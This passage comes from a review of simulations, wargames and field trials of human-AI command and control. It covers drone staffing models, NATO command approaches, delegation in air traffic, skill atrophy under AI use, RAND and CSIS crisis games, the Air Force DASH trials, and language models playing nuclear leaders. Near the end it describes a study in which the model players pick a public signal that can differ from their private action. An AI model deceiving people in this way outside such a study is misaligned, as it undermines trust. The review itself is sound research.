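It is harder to tell why functional risk ranges from 52% to 73% among the three existing drones, since their skill and experience are identical. Nissen and Place attribute the FireScout's high figure to its crews' skill and culture, but that can't explain why the ScanEagle's is so much lower. The number of people may be the reason, since the FireScout needs 18 in the model, the Triton three and the ScanEagle one. But the F/A-18, with 16 people, and the D4 aircraft, with one, both have a functional risk of 40%.

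The claim that drones need more command work also depends on the measure. On pooled missions, a pair of F/A-18s takes 13.2 person-hours of coordination and 9.8 of waiting, compared with 2.6 and 0.3 for a pair of ScanEagles. The jet can stay up for only an hour and a half, so covering a day takes 16 sorties, each of which has to be scheduled, while a ScanEagle needs only one.

The settings account for even more of the effect of interdependence, since eight of them change between the levels. The chance that a task requires communication rises from 20% for pooled missions to 50% for reciprocal and 90% for integrated ones. Under the integrated settings, the chance of an interruption also rises from 5% to 20%, the teams have less experience together, and the aircrews' experience with this kind of mission drops to low. One would expect these changes to make the missions take longer.

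In the extra runs, two F/A-18s with no drones have a mission risk of 74% under the integrated settings, double the pooled figure. An F/A-18 paired with a D5 aircraft has a slightly lower risk, 72%, and a largest backlog of 10.5 hours instead of 18.1. The higher mission risk therefore comes from the assumptions about communication, interruptions and experience. Field data would be needed to show whether real mixed missions have these problems.

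POWer produces a result that isn't obvious from its settings. When the pair of F/A-18s moves from pooled to integrated settings, rework falls from 56.6 to 40.0 person-hours, which on its own would suggest that the headquarters had improved, but mission risk, which reflects leftover mistakes, doubles. This suggests that many mistakes went uncorrected, likely because the actors were overloaded, as the largest backlog grew tenfold. The integrated settings also give the actors more junior roles, which changes how they attend to mistakes, so overload may be only part of the cause.

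Waiting also falls, from 9.8 to 3.7 person-hours, when the jets go from pooled to reciprocal missions. Nissen and Place had lowered the centralization setting for reciprocal missions, so more decisions could happen locally. The drop in waiting fits their view that the Navy should move away from its hierarchy, but several other settings changed too. They ran no model with a different chain of command, leaving that for later work, and they invite others to try other values for the settings.

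The question about machines in charge is open for the same reason. POWer could represent this arrangement if a modeller redrew the supervision links so that a crew takes its exceptions to a machine. The modeller would also have to specify how fast the machine decides and how often it is wrong. Those two numbers would probably determine the result, and POWer can't supply them. Another reason for caution is that the earlier tests of POWer against real organizations concerned people using tools ("When a simulated comparison is valid" covers validation).

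### Centralized and distributed command

The alternative that Nissen and Place favor has a name in military research: an "edge" organization, in which people at all levels share information widely and decide for themselves. A NATO research group, SAS-085, compared it with more centralized ways of commanding. NATO's *C2 Agility* describes an approach to command by how widely it spreads the right to decide, how freely the participants interact, and how widely it distributes information. Five approaches run from low to high on all three:

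- Conflicted: the participants pursue their own plans and may get in each other's way.
- De-conflicted: they agree on boundaries, such as separate areas, to stay out of each other's way.
- Coordinated: they link their plans where the plans touch.
- Collaborative: they plan together and share much more information.
- Edge: they share nearly everything and adjust to each other without waiting for orders.

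The group expected trouble from approaches that are high on one dimension and low on another. For example, if local commanders have the right to decide but the information stays at headquarters, they will decide without it.

SAS-085 ran experiments on four simulators (ELICIT, PANOPEA, IMAGE and WISE) and pooled the results. In ELICIT, participants piece together scattered facts to identify a planned attack. PANOPEA simulates naval operations against pirates. Each simulator needed its own version of the approaches because an "edge" navy differs from an "edge" team of analysts. The group also examined real events such as the 2010 Haiti earthquake.

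The outcome measure, unlike those in POWer, is agility, the ability to keep succeeding when circumstances change. The group measured it as the share of situations in which an approach succeeds. An experimenter lists situations, which may differ in the mission, the enemy or the state of communications, then simulates the approach in each one and maps where it succeeds.

Suppose there are ten situations, and the edge approach succeeds in seven and the de-conflicted approach in four. Edge is then the more agile of the two. But if edge fails in two of the four situations where the de-conflicted approach succeeds, a force that can use either approach, and notices when to switch, succeeds in nine, two more than a force that uses only edge.

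The NATO group reports that approaches with more sharing and wider decision rights are more agile but still do badly in some missions and circumstances, and that no approach was best everywhere. One reason is that an edge organization exchanges far more messages. If the network or the staff can't handle them, important information arrives late, and a simpler approach does better. The group therefore advises against always choosing the most distributed approach.

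Being able to switch approaches probably helps less in practice than on the map. A map that combines several approaches assumes that the force switches in time, which NATO admits may be unrealistic. A headquarters has to notice that circumstances have changed, know which approach now fits, and make the transition during the operation. An organization that takes its way of commanding for granted is unlikely to have learned to monitor whether it still fits. The measure also depends on the list of situations, and the events that cause the most trouble are often ones nobody thought to list.

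The measure would also suit human-AI arrangements, though these experiments weren't about machines. A bank could simulate an approval rule and a veto rule under normal business, a surge of cases, a failed connection and a faulty model update, then count the conditions under which each rule keeps losses acceptable. An average over the same conditions might hide that one rule fails completely during a surge.

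### When a controller hands over a task

*Simulating Task Sharing with Delegation for Autonomy and Authority* (Lee and Bass, 2015) describes an air traffic model in which delegation happens during the operation, when one person has too much to do. A simulated agent can do an assigned task, delay it, or delegate it to another agent, depending on how many things it can do at once and on its other attributes.

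Suppose an air traffic controller can handle three tasks at a time and five arrive together. She does three, postpones one, and delegates the fifth by telling a flight crew to keep its own distance from the aircraft ahead. Delegating leaves her with less to do, but she has to give the instruction, and the crew has to confirm it and perhaps report back. Simulation researchers call the tasks themselves taskwork and this extra communication teamwork.

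Lee and Bass varied the capacity for multitasking, the delegation of tasks and the coordination that went with it. All three affected how much work the agents did, how much of it was late and how long it took. Lee's *Simulating Human Performance of Task Sharing* describes a later version of the model, in which a controller can delegate tasks to flight crews. Changing the controller's capacity changed how busy the agents were, and delegation moved taskwork from one agent to another while creating new teamwork. A model that leaves out this new teamwork will overstate the benefits of delegation.

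Delegation can also go wrong when two sources of authority act at once. *Delegation for authority and autonomy* (2014) presents a related model, with a scenario based on the 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany. One aircraft receives a clearance from the controller and an opposing instruction from its own collision-warning system. The simulation also has to record the source of each instruction and which one the crew will follow, because counting each agent's tasks wouldn't reveal the conflict.

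### Doing the task and answering for it

*Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2015) examines what happens when one party has the authority for a task and another has the responsibility. "Authority" here means only the duty to carry out the task, and "responsibility" means accountability for the outcome. If a flight crew controls its own speed but the air traffic controller is accountable for the spacing between aircraft, authority and responsibility are mismatched, and the controller has to keep watching.

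Ijtsma and colleagues simulated three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, each with its own flight crew, and one controller on the ground. One aircraft comes from the west and two come from the east, 60 seconds apart, and the two streams merge before landing. The work falls into eight groups of actions, such as controlling speed or managing the route. The researchers defined five ways to divide the authority for these groups between air and ground, from everything on the ground to everything in the air, and five ways to divide the responsibility, then simulated all 25 combinations.

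The agents work without errors or delays, so any overload must come from how the work is divided. Whenever one agent performs an action that another is responsible for, the program automatically gives the responsible agent a monitoring action.

Giving the crews more authority moved tasks from the controller to the crews, as expected. But an agent's total load, including monitoring, depended more on its responsibilities than on its authority. A controller who hands over a task but stays responsible for it has to monitor each action instead of performing it. The load also came in bursts. In one combination, the controller had a busy period of about two minutes and three separate moments of heavy monitoring, which an average would have hidden.

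The agents needed to exchange the most information for the tasks themselves when air and ground shared the authority about equally, because each side kept needing values that the other had set. An agent that does everything doesn't have to ask anyone else for these values.

The monitoring load is the size it is because the model requires the responsible agent to check every action immediately. Real controllers check a sample and trust the rest, so the model probably overstates how much monitoring they do. Its estimate may well be accurate, though, for how much they would need to do to justify being held responsible. If AI agents do the work and a named employee is responsible for all of it, the plan should therefore include the time that employee needs for checking. The method used by Ijtsma and colleagues can estimate this load before the system is built, so that it isn't discovered afterwards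 and mistaken for human error.

### A manager that learns whom to trust

In all these models, the experimenter writes the rules for who does what. Other research lets a program learn them. Fuchs's *Optimized Delegation between AI and Human Agents* describes a team in which either member may make mistakes and a separate manager decides who is in control. The task is to navigate an environment to a goal.

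Both team members are programs. Some use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will eventually bring. Others use instance-based learning, a model of human decision-making in which the agent recalls how similar situations turned out. Fuchs adds artificial errors to their navigation. The manager predicts how each member will behave and uses these predictions to decide which one gets control, which can make up for either member's weaknesses.

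*Optimizing delegation between human and AI collaborative agents* adds the complication that the members may represent the environment differently, so an action available to one may be unavailable to the other or lead to a different result. The manager uses examples of their successes and failures to learn when to authorize each of them.

This work predates today's AI agents, and its simulated humans are simple. The arrangement is unusual because the manager is software and the person acts only when the manager hands over control. It is close to a minotaur, a team in which the AI directs the people. It also raises a problem that simulations with imposed errors can't show. A manager that rates the AI as more reliable will call on the person less often. The person may then become less reliable from lack of practice, so the manager's choices would be part of the reason it rates the person poorly.

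### Skill that fades with disuse

*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) simulates this kind of decline in NetLogo, a widely used program for agent-based models. The simulation has 1,000 workers, each with six skills rated between 0 and 1. Tasks arrive at random, and each requires certain skills at a certain level. The worker either does the task alone or uses AI.

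Two quantities describe how hard a task feels. The mismatch is the average shortfall between the skills the task requires and the skills the worker has, with any surplus counted as zero. The effort is then

effort = λ₁ × mismatch + λ₂ × (difficulty + a random disturbance)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. High effort pushes workers toward the AI. After each task, every skill that the task used changes by this rule:

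new skill = old skill + α × (1 − old skill) × required level

The learning rate α is 0.05 for work done alone and 0.00105 for work done with AI, so a worker learns about 48 times as much alone. If a worker with a skill of 0.5 does a task that requires 0.8, doing it alone raises the skill by 0.02, and doing it with AI raises it by 0.0004.

Repeated reliance on AI also reduces workers' skills at an atrophy rate, which Di Santi and Florida set at 0.002, 0.003 or 0.004 in their main experiments. They don't give the formula for this loss. If the program subtracts the rate from a worker's skill after each assisted task, every such task causes a net loss, because the worker can gain at most 0.00105 from it.

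The simulation starts with a period without AI, then makes AI available, and finally shifts to more complex tasks. At intervals it switches the AI off and measures how well the workers do alone. Di Santi and Florida compare workers who always use AI, workers who hardly use it, and a mixed group whose setting is one half. In the runs below, the mixed group ends up using AI for more than three-quarters of its tasks, because in the model relying on AI leads to more reliance on it. The table shows results for the mixed group at three atrophy rates.

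| Atrophy rate | Tasks done with AI | Remaining skill | Performance with AI available | Performance with AI off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 84% | 0.33 | 0.965 | 0.606 |
| 0.002 | 79% | 0.54 | 0.972 | 0.651 |
| 0 | 76% | 1.00 | 0.979 | 0.713 |

The three rows look almost the same when AI is available. A manager who saw only finished work would not know that the workers in the top row had lost two-thirds of their skill.

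When the AI becomes unavailable, performance in the middle row drops from 0.97 to 0.65. Most of this drop comes from losing a very good tool, because performance falls to 0.71 even among workers who have lost no skill. Only about 0.06 comes from skill atrophy, though that share might be larger in a job where performance depends more steeply on skill.

Di Santi and Florida emphasize the drift rate, the change in unaided performance from one AI-off test to the next, and regard a negative rate as the sign of harmful delegation. The measure shows very little in their own results. It is 0.0000 in the top row and 0.0001 in the bottom row, with a standard deviation of 0.0037. Even workers who always use AI, and who keep hardly any skill, have a rate of only −0.0004. This is probably because the figures come from the end of each run, when skills have already fallen and settled. An organization that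 began such tests a few years after introducing AI could miss the loss of skill in the same way, so it would do better to compare unaided performance with a test from before the AI arrived.

The other main measure is whether the team beats the better of its two members:

gain = (team performance − best performance alone) / best performance alone

The gain was never positive in the main experiments. The mixed group scored −0.028 at an atrophy rate of 0.002, and removing atrophy improved this only to −0.021. But these figures imply that the AI alone scored 1.0, a perfect score, so no team could have beaten it. Di Santi and Florida then tried 2,640 other combinations of settings, some with weaker AI, and again found no gain. They report that the gain never exceeded about −0.068, which is hard to reconcile with the better scores in their main experiments.

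They identify the underlying cause themselves. In the model, the result of an assisted task is simply the AI's result, so the person's skill makes no difference to it. When they added a term that lets skill contribute,

assisted performance = AI performance + s × human performance × AI performance

the team beat both of its members in 556 of 1,215 runs. That took a value of s of about 0.25 or more, and it happened only when the AI's reliability was 0.5 or 0.7, never at 0.9. This shows that a model needs some way for people to contribute before it can find that they do. It is no evidence that real teams have such a term, or how large it would be.

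Di Santi and Florida's model includes workers who accept the AI's help but, as oversight would require, no one who reviews it for mistakes. A modeller could apply their learning rule to the reviewers in the queueing models, so that reviewers get better at spotting errors with each case they work through in full and worse with each one they approve at a glance. An arrangement that puts a person on the loop might then perform very well in the first simulated year and poorly in the fifth, because the person who is supposed to step in has had too little practice.

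## Wargames and timed trials with human players

The simulated workers and controllers in the previous sections follow rules that a modeller wrote. Wargames and live-player trials put real people in those roles, so the modeller doesn't have to guess how often an officer will defer to a machine or what a crew will do after a defeat. The drawback is that these trials produce far less data than a program that can repeat a mission 5,000 times, because few institutions can assemble thirty experienced officers more than once or twice.

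Wargames and trials also serve different purposes. Wargames are good for discovering possibilities. Yuna Wong, who designs games at the research institute RAND, likes the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that nobody, however intelligent, can list the things that have not occurred to them. Trials measure how much difference a known change makes, which requires a comparison.

### Autonomy settings as a signal

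For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong and colleagues at RAND ran a wargame to learn whether a crisis would escalate at machine speed if machines made decisions at that speed. The scenario, which Wong describes in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), is set in a future where China is the dominant power in its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it. All four countries have AI and autonomous systems, including weapons.

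Players could choose how much of the decision to leave to their systems, and they used these autonomy settings strategically to signal resolve and commitment. Nuclear deterrence uses similar reasoning: a threat is more believable if the side making it has given up some of its ability to back down. If a ship will fire without human approval, its owner has less room to hesitate, and a rival who knows this has a reason to keep away.

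The same change removes the pause in which somebody might notice a misunderstanding. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, which Wong says the players could not manage. The fighting killed people, although the designers had speculated that robots might destroy only each other while people hardly cared. Once people died, Wong says, it was "a different game". RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

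This was one exploratory game, with no second run in which the same players had slower machines. It therefore shows a way that a crisis could get out of hand, without showing how likely that is. The use of the settings as signals is the more useful finding for anyone who builds simulations. A commander may loosen human control during a crisis because the enemy is watching, and a model that holds the arrangement constant can't represent this. (A signal of this kind also works only if the rival can see it, and a software setting is harder to see than a ship.)

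Another RAND project came closer to comparing fixed arrangements. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) added remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles to a commercial tabletop game about company-sized battles. In such a game, however, the designers' statistics limit how well each vehicle fights.

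### A randomized crisis game

*Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, criticizes warnings about AI and escalation for relying on literature reviews, invented scenarios and illustrative games. To get firmer evidence, CSIS researchers ran two tabletop exercises as a randomized trial in early 2023, with 29 players who each had at least ten years of experience in national security.

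The players made decisions for Green State, which has nuclear weapons and a treaty with a small ally, Orange State. Orange has a maritime dispute with Purple State, another nuclear power. Purple's moves followed a script that escalated no matter what Green did, although the players didn't know this. Game designers call such a game "1.5-sided". The format gives up some realism so that every player faces the same provocations.

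The researchers assigned players at random to two groups, in separate rooms, and gave both the same briefing except for one intelligence estimate. One group learned how advanced Purple's AI was compared with Green's. The other knew that Purple had AI, but not how capable it was or how Purple used it. The game then had three rounds:

- In a crisis short of war, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. Six were diplomatic, six informational, six military and six economic, and each set ran from 1 (mild) to 6 (severe).
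- Purple then hit an airfield and a naval base in Orange with cruise missiles, killing perhaps 20 of Orange's personnel and four military advisers from Green. Players chose a military response and decided which part of Purple's military network to attack, such as its sensors, its communications or its weapons.
- Finally, Purple struck targets across both countries, including Green's intelligence satellites and early-warning radars, and players chose again.

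In the last two rounds, players also rated the risk that their response would lead to nuclear escalation.

CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in their first-round strategy, their choice of network targets or their ratings of nuclear risk. More than 60% of the players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, and nobody relied on military options alone. CSIS concludes that AI capabilities had no observable effect on strategy.

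One comparison did produce a significant difference. In the third round, players who didn't know how good Purple's AI was chose more aggressive conventional strikes, which they defended as "escalating to de-escalate". Those who knew chose limited strikes and hoped to leave Purple a way out. The difference was in the same direction in the first round, when the uninformed group took 60% of its options from level 3 of the scale, compared with 36% for the informed group, and chose the mildest options four times, compared with ten.

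A trial with 29 players can easily miss a moderate effect, and these players discussed the crisis in their rooms, so their answers weren't independent. CSIS wants more observations, a wider range of participants, more players from outside the United States, and additional treatments such as a rival without AI. That treatment matters most because both groups in this trial faced a rival that had AI. The trial therefore provides some evidence about the effect of not knowing how good a rival's AI is, but very little about whether AI itself makes crises more dangerous.

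The CSIS result doesn't contradict RAND's because no machine made a decision in the CSIS game. Purple's moves were scripted, and the players on Green's side discussed each choice before making it, so nothing could escalate at machine speed. RAND's game had fast machines but nothing to compare them with. A test of RAND's claim would combine the two designs. It would randomly assign some teams weapons that need approval and others weapons that fire unless somebody vetoes them, then count how many teams in each group ended up in a fight they hadn't wanted.

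### The Air Force's timed trials

Since April 2025, the US Air Force has tested AI tools with battle staffs in Las Vegas, in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The participants are mostly air battle managers, the officers and enlisted personnel who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. In each two-week event, software teams build tools and revise them as the battle managers try them in simulated combat.

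The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 decisions, and each DASH round in 2025 dealt with one of them. The task in DASH-1 was to determine what could and should be done about something on the battlefield, such as striking, rescuing or resupplying it. In DASH-2, it was to choose the best available weapon system for a target. In DASH-3, it was to develop whole courses of action, for example to protect a disabled Navy ship or reroute aircraft whose base had been damaged. A larger event in May 2026, called MASH, combined these three tasks in one sequence.

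| Round | Teams building tools | Comparison | Main reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Four companies, one military team | US and Canadian crews without AI, then with it in a similar scenario | Decisions seven times faster; three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Six companies, one military team | Crews without AI and crews with it | Recommendations in under 10 seconds; 30 times as many options |
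| DASH-3, September 2025 | Six companies, one military team | Plans by US, Canadian and British personnel, and plans by the AI tools | Up to 90% faster; 97% of the best tool's plans viable, against 48% of the human plans |
| MASH, May 2026 | Six companies, one military team | Crews before and after they received the tools | One officer's estimate: five or six tasks in the time of one |

*Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming* (Henley, 2025) reports the DASH-1 results. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (U.S. Department of War, 2025) reports those for DASH-2, and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports those for DASH-3. Deb Henley is a public affairs official with the Air Force wing involved in the trials. The Air Force described the results of the first two rounds as initial.

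### What the clock measured

The reported time savings are similar in all three rounds of 2025. Seven times faster means 86% less time. For DASH-2, the officer in charge, Colonel John Ohlund, also gave a figure of sixteen times faster, or 94% less time. The reported saving for DASH-3 is up to 90%.

These figures measure different things, however. The DASH-1 figure is the average time that people and software together took to reach a decision. DASH-2's ten seconds is how long the software took to make a recommendation. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, one battle manager said the whole process took about ten minutes without AI. A sixteen-fold speedup would cut that to about 37 seconds, while ten seconds would be a sixty-fold speedup. In DASH-3, the tools produced a plan in under a minute, compared with about 19 minutes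 for people, but a commander still has to read the machine's plan and decide whether to use it. Of these headline figures, only DASH-1's seven-fold gain clearly includes the person's part of the work.

Software can generate more solutions than a person has time to read. Two companies in DASH-2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems within an hour, or about 300 per problem. Reading them all at five seconds each would take more than eight hours. The tools ranked their solutions, so an operator could look at just the top few. But an operator who chooses among the top three of 300 solutions has let the software reject the other 297, so the quality of the decision depends heavily on the ranking.

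In DASH-1 and DASH-2, the software made errors about as often as people did. But if it offers thirty times as many options at the same error rate, it also offers thirty times as many bad ones. About 70% of one company's DASH-2 recommendations were valid. At that rate, a set of 6,000 options would include 1,800 flawed ones. Ohlund said a single fix would have raised the company's valid share above 90%.

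### People outside their usual work

DASH-3's comparison of 97% with 48% is the most striking in the series, but Ohlund warned against reading too much into it. He told Breaking Defense, in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, that the Air Force had deliberately given the participants unfamiliar problems. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites, jamming and cyberattacks. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare.

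The participants had about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand, then an hour to solve the problems under pressure, using unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. Unlike the best software, people forgot or misremembered what they had read. The 48% figure therefore reflects how staff perform on unfamiliar problems in a hurry. This is useful to know because wars produce many such problems, but it probably doesn't predict well how staff do their normal work.

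The winning tool's developers had also cleaned up the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form their software could use. The time the tool took to produce a plan does not include this preparation. The Air Force has published a validity figure only for the best tool, and the best of several will usually score higher than a typical one, partly through luck. A headquarters staff would have to choose a tool before knowing which one would do best.

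No one faced the full difficulty of real operations. Organizers added bad weather by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. According to Ohlund, none of the tools was ready for operational use, and drawing up courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward a plan that a force can carry out.

### The 2026 rounds

MASH addressed part of this last problem by joining three steps. One tool suggested what to do about a target, a second matched weapons to that action, and a third added the supporting aircraft and other forces. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*) that each simulation used three tools from different industry teams. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

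Errors can compound when tools are used in sequence. If three tools are each right 90% of the time, their errors are independent and a later tool can't repair an earlier mistake, all three will be right only 73% of the time. A person who checks the work between steps could stop a mistake before the next tool builds on it, but would also slow the process down. MASH would have been a good place to compare a check after every step with a single check at the end, but the published accounts don't mention such a comparison.

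They also give no validity figures. Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way and the initial trends resembled those of earlier rounds. The estimate in the table comes from an air battle manager whom Henley quotes in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. He said that a week earlier a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they could finish five or six. By then, his team also had another week of practice.

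Another DASH round followed in July 2026, with a crew led by a US Space Force officer. The round compared baseline runs with runs that used the companies' tools, and software showed operators and developers each trial's results in real time. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no speed or validity figures for this round.

### What the DASH accounts leave out

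Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans in DASH-3. It is unclear from the public accounts who the graders were, what "viable and tactically valid" meant, or whether the graders knew which plans came from software. In MASH, the people who used the tools also served as "expert evaluators", with the developers sitting directly behind them. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but the evaluators were not neutral judges of the tools because they had helped shape them for two weeks.

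The sample sizes are missing too. A score of 48% could mean 12 valid plans out of 25 or 120 out of 250, and chance could affect the smaller sample much more. The accounts also don't show how widely scores varied between crews, or whether one strong crew accounted for most of the gain.

In DASH-1, every crew worked without AI first and then used it in a similar but not identical scenario, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The usual remedy is to have half the crews use AI first and half use it second. If the crews that used AI first gained almost the same advantage from it, practice could not be the main reason for that advantage.

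There is no sign that the Air Force planted errors in the AI's advice to see whether operators would catch them. The tools did make real errors in DASH-2. Captain Steven Mohan, a participant, told DefenseScoop that they sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognize a message. Counting how many of those errors the battle managers accepted would have directly measured automation bias. In DASH-3, Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. That is a good result for the software, but it leaves the operators' vigilance untested. A crew that approved everything from the best tool without reading it would score 97% and finish before a crew that checked each plan.

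The trials also kept the formal oversight arrangement the same. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund uses "in the loop" for a person who helps to construct the options, and "on the loop" for a person who receives options the computer has sorted and ranked, then makes the final decision. In the more common usage, both people are in the loop, because nothing happens until they decide. The commander of the squadron that hosts DASH told SIGNAL Media that a human will always be the final decision-maker. So far, DASH provides evidence about giving a human decision-maker better tools, but doesn't show whether requiring human approval works better than allowing a human veto.

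### A flawed plan as a starting point

One DASH-3 participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave the staff a solid starting point. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes an incident at the US Army War College in which such a starting point went wrong. It happened on July 18, 2025, in a game during a course for Army staff officers. One team could use Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran the language model GPT-4o on a classified network.

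The organizers had discouraged the team from using AI at the start because of problems in earlier games. As soon as the rules allowed it, the players asked Donovan for a plan. The plan looked reasonable but didn't account for the limits on the team's resources. About thirty minutes into play, the players realized they couldn't carry it out. Even then, one of them answered, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change course.

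They attribute this to two biases, anchoring and automation bias. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or idea one sees, which would explain why the players worked within Donovan's plan for half an hour. It can also happen with a human colleague's plan. The player's remark is a clearer case of automation bias, since the team had already found the evidence against the plan.

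Their other example is weaker. On July 1, 2025, a class of Army strategists worked out a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor Donovan brought up Taiwan, which the lead facilitator considered an important omission. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that generative AI can't reason its way to possibilities outside its data. But the scenario didn't mention Taiwan, and the students missed it too. One omission by a 2024 model can't support a claim about what all such systems can ever do. The exercise does show that an AI adviser won't necessarily fill the gaps in a group's thinking. The students' final proposal was also much less aggressive than the machine's first suggestion, so an AI's first idea doesn't always limit what people go on to propose.

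Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". They don't report how often teams without AI overlook a resource limit, and staff officers surely did so long before language models existed. They recommend that people think about a problem before consulting the AI, and a trial could test this advice. An experimenter could have half the teams write their own plan before seeing the AI's, and give the other half the AI's plan at once. The AI plans would contain the same hidden flaw in both groups, and the experimenter would measure how many teams found it and how long they took. Such a trial would combine the War College's interest in errors with the timing and larger staff of DASH.

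### One commander and two advisers

*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) describes a laboratory game that included flawed advice and kept a full record of every decision. Each participant commanded an aircraft carrier group against a computer-controlled enemy. One AI agent, DefenseAI, recommended how many aircraft to send to protect the player's own carrier, and another, OffenseAI, recommended how many to send against the enemy's. The player could follow or ignore either recommendation and made the final allocation.

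A game lasted up to seven minutes. Once a minute, the player had 30 seconds to decide how to use the five available aircraft while the battle continued. Each aircraft could fly only once and stayed active for at most two minutes, so a player who launched all five at once would soon have none left. The score was the damage to the enemy's carrier minus the damage to the player's own. The screen showed a running score, but a launch could take a while to affect it, and by then both agents had usually given the player more advice.

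Parakh and Feigh recruited 30 people and analyzed the games of 26, all of them video game players between 18 and 39. Each played two practice games and six test games, for a payment of $15 to $25 that depended on the results. The experiment varied three things:

- Half of the 26 saw a confidence score beside each recommendation.
- Sixteen met an easy game before their first hard one, and ten met the hard one first.
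- Everyone had well-trained advisers in the medium and hard games and poorly trained advisers in the easy games.

Because of the last choice, advice quality changed together with game difficulty, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Parakh and Feigh then pooled all the groups to study how players changed their strategy from one game to the next, so they don't report whether the confidence scores helped.

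DefenseAI tended to recommend sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, but players generally scored better when they waited and sent aircraft a few at a time. Parakh and Feigh judged that the timing of attacks mattered less, so a player who had done badly should have changed the defense. Many instead kept roughly the same defense and attacked later in the next game. Parakh and Feigh call this biased error attribution, because the players corrected something that OffenseAI advised on when the main problem was DefenseAI's advice.

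Heavy losses also made players more cautious. They moved toward defensive strategies significantly more after a score of −4 or worse than after +4 or better (p = 0.043), but the difference was not significant with milder cutoffs of −1 and +1 (p = 0.135).

The statistical case for misattribution is weaker than it looks. Parakh and Feigh support it with a regression on counts of players' moves between strategies, and its coefficients and standard errors can be converted back into the counts behind them. For the cases in which players kept a balanced defense from one game to the next, the first games break down like this:

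| Timing of attack | Bad result (final score shown as 0) | Good result (score of 1 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 16 | 8 |
| Late | 6 | 17 |

A standard test of association between timing and result in this table gives 8.01, the value Parakh and Feigh report (p = 0.005). The significant finding is therefore that early attacks more often went with bad results, in 16 of 24 games compared with 6 of 23. It doesn't show that players were more likely to change their timing after a bad result. Their charts do show many players switching from early to late attacks after bad games, but given these counts, the switch may have been a reasonable lesson. The difficulty of the games could also explain part of the pattern.

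After each game, the players rated their trust in each adviser and answered whether it had given completely wrong advice. These answers would show more directly whom the players blamed, but Parakh and Feigh haven't analyzed them yet, which they list among the study's limits. Another limit is that they measured errors of attribution against a sequence of AI recommendations from runs without a human player. Once a player departs from that sequence, the battle and the advice change, so some players never faced the decisions that served as the standard.

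Working out which agent caused a failure is still a real problem, and it grows as people move from approving single actions to reviewing results. A person over the loop who supervises several agents often learns of a failure much later, and then has to decide which agent's limits to tighten. Parakh and Feigh suggest interfaces that show how much each decision contributed to the outcome. A simulator can calculate this by replaying a lost game with only the defense changed and then with only the attack changed, which isn't possible in real operations. A follow-up experiment could show these replays to half the players and measure whether those players correct the right adviser more often in the next game.

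## Language models in place of human players

Experienced officers are scarce, which is why the trials with human players were so small. Researchers can get around this shortage by using stand-ins, language models that play humans in a simulation. League and Dawson, writing for War on the Rocks, estimate that AI players allow hundreds of runs in hours instead of dozens over months. A researcher can also give every stand-in the same briefing, change one line of it, and read the reasoning each one wrote before it moved. That text may not show how the model reached its choice, though. Few studies have checked whether stand-ins decide as people would.

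### How a stand-in is built

In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games.

Each player starts with a role description that tells the model whom it represents and what the situation is. For example, one of Payne's states has better technology but weaker conventional forces than its rival, whose leader likes risk.

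A language model playing the game retains nothing from one turn to the next unless the program puts earlier events back into its prompt, so the designer decides what the player remembers. Payne's program gives moves less weight as they age, but it keeps a record of any occasion when the rival went far beyond what it had announced.

The models in Payne's simulation choose from 30 moves, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They see descriptions of the moves without numbers or ranks. Each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts the opponent's next move, and picks a public signal and a private action, which need not match. Both sides choose at the same time.

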